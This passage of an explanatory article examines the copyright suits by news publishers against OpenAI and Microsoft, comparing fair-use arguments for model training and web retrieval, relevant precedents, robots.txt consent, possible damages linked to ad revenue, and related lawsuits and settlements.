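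On market harm, OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, found that people who took up ChatGPT did not visit the plaintiffs' websites any less. OpenAI says the publishers criticize his analysis but offer none of their own. It adds that over 95% of the Times works in the case predate November 2015 and that two-thirds predate 1981. Few people cancel a newspaper subscription because a chatbot was trained on decades-old articles, so this argument is strong for old articles in training data but much weaker for a new review that ChatGPT fetches today.

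The US government supports OpenAI on training. The Department of Justice told Stein on 1 September that requiring licences would hold back American AI, favour the largest technology companies and mostly benefit old media groups with big archives. But it took no position on retrieval and treated ChatGPT's outputs as a separate question. It also noted that publishers can sell AI companies special access to real-time and paywalled content whether or not training is fair use.

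### Why retrieval may lose where training wins

Fair use depends on the particular use, so copying the same article can be lawful for one purpose and unlawful for another. In a brief supporting neither party on 29 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not, according to Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*.

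A single article hardly affects a model trained on billions of pages. But retrieval copies passages from a particular page because they answer a user's question, so the page's author may lose that reader. Wikimedia says neither side has sufficiently examined how this disrupts the flow of information between authors and their audiences.

Wikimedia wants AI companies to follow its licences, which require credit and the same open terms for reuse, but it isn't asking for money. Unlike the publishers, it argues that scraping a page shouldn't count as a "use" under copyright law. Its brief is harder to dismiss as self-interested because it agrees with OpenAI on training and with the publishers on retrieval, though a non-profit that depends on volunteers has its own reasons to want credit.

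OpenAI describes retrieval, which it calls Browse, as a research tool that extracts facts. If someone asks when a museum opens today, ChatGPT first gets links and short extracts from Bing, then requests only the pages that look relevant. OpenAI says that more than 96% of the copies the publishers complain about were only Bing's short extracts, and that ChatGPT never requested the pages behind them. The system also limits how many words from one source can appear in an answer.

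Opening hours are an easy case for OpenAI because nobody owns them. A camera review is harder because it mixes measurements with the reviewer's judgements and wording. Even if ChatGPT's answer borrows none of the wording, the publisher can object to the copy ChatGPT made in order to read the review. OpenAI's defence is that copying a work to extract its facts is a recognized fair use.

The appeals court whose rulings bind Stein has decided two relevant cases differently. Google Books favours OpenAI, since the court allowed Google to copy whole books to build a search tool that showed only small pieces of them. In 2018 the same court ruled against TVEyes, a service that recorded television news and let paying clients search for clips and watch them. TVEyes delivered the original footage, whereas ChatGPT writes a new answer. The publishers have to persuade Stein that an answer can replace an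 article without repeating it, and that copyright forbids the copying that makes such answers possible. This argument is the least settled part of the dispute and the most closely related to the ads.

OpenAI's fallback argument is that publishers gave it permission by leaving their sites open. It announced in March 2023 that two lines in a robots.txt file would block its browsing program, and the Times waited nearly a year to add them. The publishers answer that copyright isn't an "opt out" regime and that they objected through their terms of use, their blocking and their lawsuits. If Stein accepts OpenAI's argument, a publisher that lets the search crawler in today may be agreeing to the retrieval it wants payment for. The argument is much weaker where TollBit found ChatGPT-User visiting sites despite a ban in robots.txt.

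### What Stein can decide now

Stein had not ruled by early December. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that he approved the filing of 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, Stein dismissed some claims in August. The publishers also withdrew a key study after OpenAI showed that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

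The publishers have asked for summary judgment on retrieval against Microsoft only. They say the claim against OpenAI must wait for a decision on their July request for sanctions, in which they accuse OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about whether it could search its training data and chat logs for their articles. But OpenAI has asked Stein to rule that its retrieval is lawful. If he agrees, the publishers lose that claim unless they win on appeal. If he refuses, the claim will most likely go to trial rather than be decided against OpenAI in this round.

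| Final ruling | What it would mean for ad money |
|---|---|
| Training and retrieval are both fair use | Publishers can only bargain, by blocking crawlers or selling special access |
| Training is fair use, retrieval is not | OpenAI needs licences for pages it fetches, and publishers can ask for a share of the ads beside them |
| Retrieval is fair use, training is not | Publishers can claim damages for training, but can't easily link an article to an ad |
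| Neither is fair use | Publishers can claim for both, and OpenAI has the most reason to settle |

Under US copyright law, a publisher that wins can recover either its own losses plus the infringer's profits from the infringement, or a fixed amount per work, called statutory damages. Neither would automatically give the publisher a percentage of ad sales.

A claim for OpenAI's profits is the most direct legal route to the ad money. The publisher has to show revenue connected with the copying, and OpenAI then has to prove its costs and how much of the money came from something else. In the earlier example, ads earned $10 with two publishers' pages and $6 without them, so the dispute would be over $4 before costs. No outsider now has the records needed to work out that figure, but a judge could order OpenAI to produce them. The court in this case has already made OpenAI hand over 20 million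 conversations. But if the answers cost more to produce than the ads brought in, there might be no profit to award.

Statutory damages have nothing to do with ads, but they could be far larger. They normally start at $750 per work, and the publishers want each article to count as one work. The Times lists 6,030,928 articles from a 97-year period, which would come to at least $4.5 billion. If each daily issue counted as one work instead, the minimum would be about $27 million. OpenAI disputes the per-article count, as well as the ownership and registration of millions of articles. A realistic chance of damages in the billions would put publishers in a strong position to negotiate a share of future ad revenue.

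### More suits, and a settlement

Other newspapers have sued without waiting for Stein. In June, publishers of nearly 400 local and regional papers sued OpenAI and Microsoft, according to PYMNTS's *400 Newspapers Sue Microsoft and OpenAI, Alleging Content Theft for AI* (2026). *The Seattle Times* and *Newsday* followed in September, according to Chen's *Two more news organizations sue OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2026).

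USA Today Co. and 13 affiliated publishers sued OpenAI on 8 October. They allege that OpenAI trained its models on hundreds of thousands of their articles and that GPT-5.6 reproduces them, according to PayAuthors' summary of the complaint, *USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI released that model after it began selling ads, so this suit may be a better place than the Times' case to argue about ad revenue. USA Today Co. earns money from AI licences with other companies, which helps it argue that a market for such licences exists.

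*Folha de S.Paulo* settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. It had recently announced a separate deal with Google, according to Tobitt. A publisher that settles can get paid years before a final judgment, and OpenAI avoids the risk of a ruling that other publishers could use as precedent. Each of those publishers still has to sue or negotiate for itself.
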